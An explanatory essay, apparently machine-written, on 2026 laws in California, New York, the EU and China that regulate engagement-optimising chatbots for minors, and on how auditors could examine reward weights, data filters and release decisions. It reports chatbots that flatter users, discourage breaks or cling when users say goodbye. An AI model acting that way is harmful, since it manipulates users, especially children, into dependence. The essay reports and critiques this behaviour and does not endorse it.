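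SB 1119 is the most detailed of the American laws. By default, it limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off push notifications and most memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The first two behaviors cover much of what the goodbye study found in companion apps.

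One provision may affect training directly. It lets a company use personal information gathered from a child through the chatbot only to provide or maintain the service, keep it safe, or meet legal obligations. Training a reward model on a child's return visits doesn't obviously fit any of these purposes. A company could argue that improving the model is part of maintaining the service, or that it had removed everything that identified the child.

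The law also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the main replacement rules. California children may therefore have less protection during those six months than they have now.

New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, lists 12 features that chatbots may not use with minors. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans flattery, emotional appeals, any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user, and the use of personal information from earlier sessions. Its definition of a chatbot is broad enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Companies have about two months to prepare (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

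One of the 12 features is "outputs that optimize user engagement that supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. This is the only mention of optimising engagement in any of the four American laws. The wording is odd because developers optimise models, and a single reply can't show what a developer was aiming for. The ban also depends on the company's own guardrails, so a company with strict guardrails can break it more easily than one with hardly any.

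The penalties may matter more for training. New York can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it, including a reward model. The state could also have a chatbot shut down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

The EU's ban covers adults as well. It applies to purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Because the effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's choices. But the technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, so a chatbot that uses a teaser to keep people talking for an extra minute would probably not be banned. A clearer case, from the European Commission's guidelines,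 is a game that uses AI to offer children unpredictable, personalised rewards so that they play compulsively. A separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026, and the Commission has been planning a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design more generally.

China's draft came closest to regulating the training objective. It forbade companies from having the design goal of replacing users' social contact, controlling their psychology or inducing dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, banned obstacles to leaving, and required separate consent before a company could train on users' interactions. But a company that rewards return visits could avoid the ban on design goals by describing its goal as user satisfaction.

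### Objections to regulating engagement

Many adults want a warm companion, and a law against warmth would take that away from them. Such a loss can hurt a lot, as Replika's users showed in 2023. The American rules on flattery and time limits largely avoid this problem because they apply only to minors, and in California parents can loosen the time limits. Companies could let adults set their own limits, which reduced use in the social media experiment without overriding anyone's wishes.

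Others object that nobody can define engagement precisely enough to regulate it. The clause dropped from SB 243, for example, would have covered a language tutor that suggests practising again tomorrow. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint about California's new law on addictive social media. The group argued that the law's definition was so broad that it would amount to banning under-16s from social media.

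A more precise law could name the data, for example by forbidding companies from using a child's session length or return visits as training labels or in release decisions. The tutor could still suggest another lesson. But companies would have a reason to look for substitutes that the law doesn't name, such as Meta's hearts or its annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. Since a broad rule would also restrict good products, a narrow rule combined with tests of how the chatbot behaves seems the better compromise.

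Industry groups also object to the cost. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119's duties overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network argued that they would burden start-ups most. Legislators responded by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. The exemption helps start-ups, but it probably also covers every company that mainly sells companionship. In August 2026, Character.AI was earning money from subscriptions and advertising at a rate of about $64 million a year. OpenAI, which supported the law, will need an audit by 2029.

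### What an auditor would have to see

SB 1119 gives auditors access to the documents they reasonably need to check compliance, but companies can protect trade secrets by requiring auditors to read the documents on site. The law has no rule about rewards, so it is unclear whether auditors can see training records. An auditor could argue that a company that trains its chatbot to bring children back has not taken reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from urging them to return. To make that case, the auditor would need records of the rewards, the data filters and the release decisions.

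Reward weights alone can mislead an auditor. If a company scores replies with $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$, the influence of signal $k$ on which reply wins is roughly $w_k\sigma_k$, its weight times the standard deviation of its scores across replies to the same message. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and predicted return visits have a weight of 0.1. If helpfulness scores typically vary by 0.1 and return scores by 1, their influences are 0.07 and 0.10. The company could truthfully report that helpfulness has seven times the weight, although return visits have more effect on the model. The auditor therefore needs a sample of scored replies as well as the weights. She also needs to know what each reward model learned to predict, including the instructions to annotators, because a score labelled "quality" may measure how engaging people found the reply.

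Filters that select training replies can have the same effect as a reward, even though they aren't in the reward formula, so the auditor should compare the replies before and after each filter. If 20% of the candidates end with a question but 50% of the selected replies do, the filter is training the model to ask questions. She should also check how many training examples come from the heaviest users and whether any come from minors.

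For release decisions, she needs the results for every candidate, including the rejected ones. Managers may look at return visits on a dashboard even if the written policy leaves them out, and the pattern of their choices can reveal this. If a company picks from ten candidates five times and return rates are unrelated to what it considers, the chance that it picks the version with the most returns all five times is 1 in 100,000. But useful versions also tend to bring people back, so five such picks wouldn't prove that the company selected on returns. Stronger evidence would be a version that was chosen with the most returns but worse scores for helpfulness and reliance. HH would be an example if its records confirm what OpenAI's employees described.

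A regulator could do some checks without access to a company's records, such as repeating the goodbye study's audit of companion apps after every major update. With 200 simulated conversations per app, it could measure a rate of clinging replies like Chai's 13.5% to within about five percentage points. The audit could show whether these replies have become more common, though not what caused them, and the auditor would then know where to look in the company's records.
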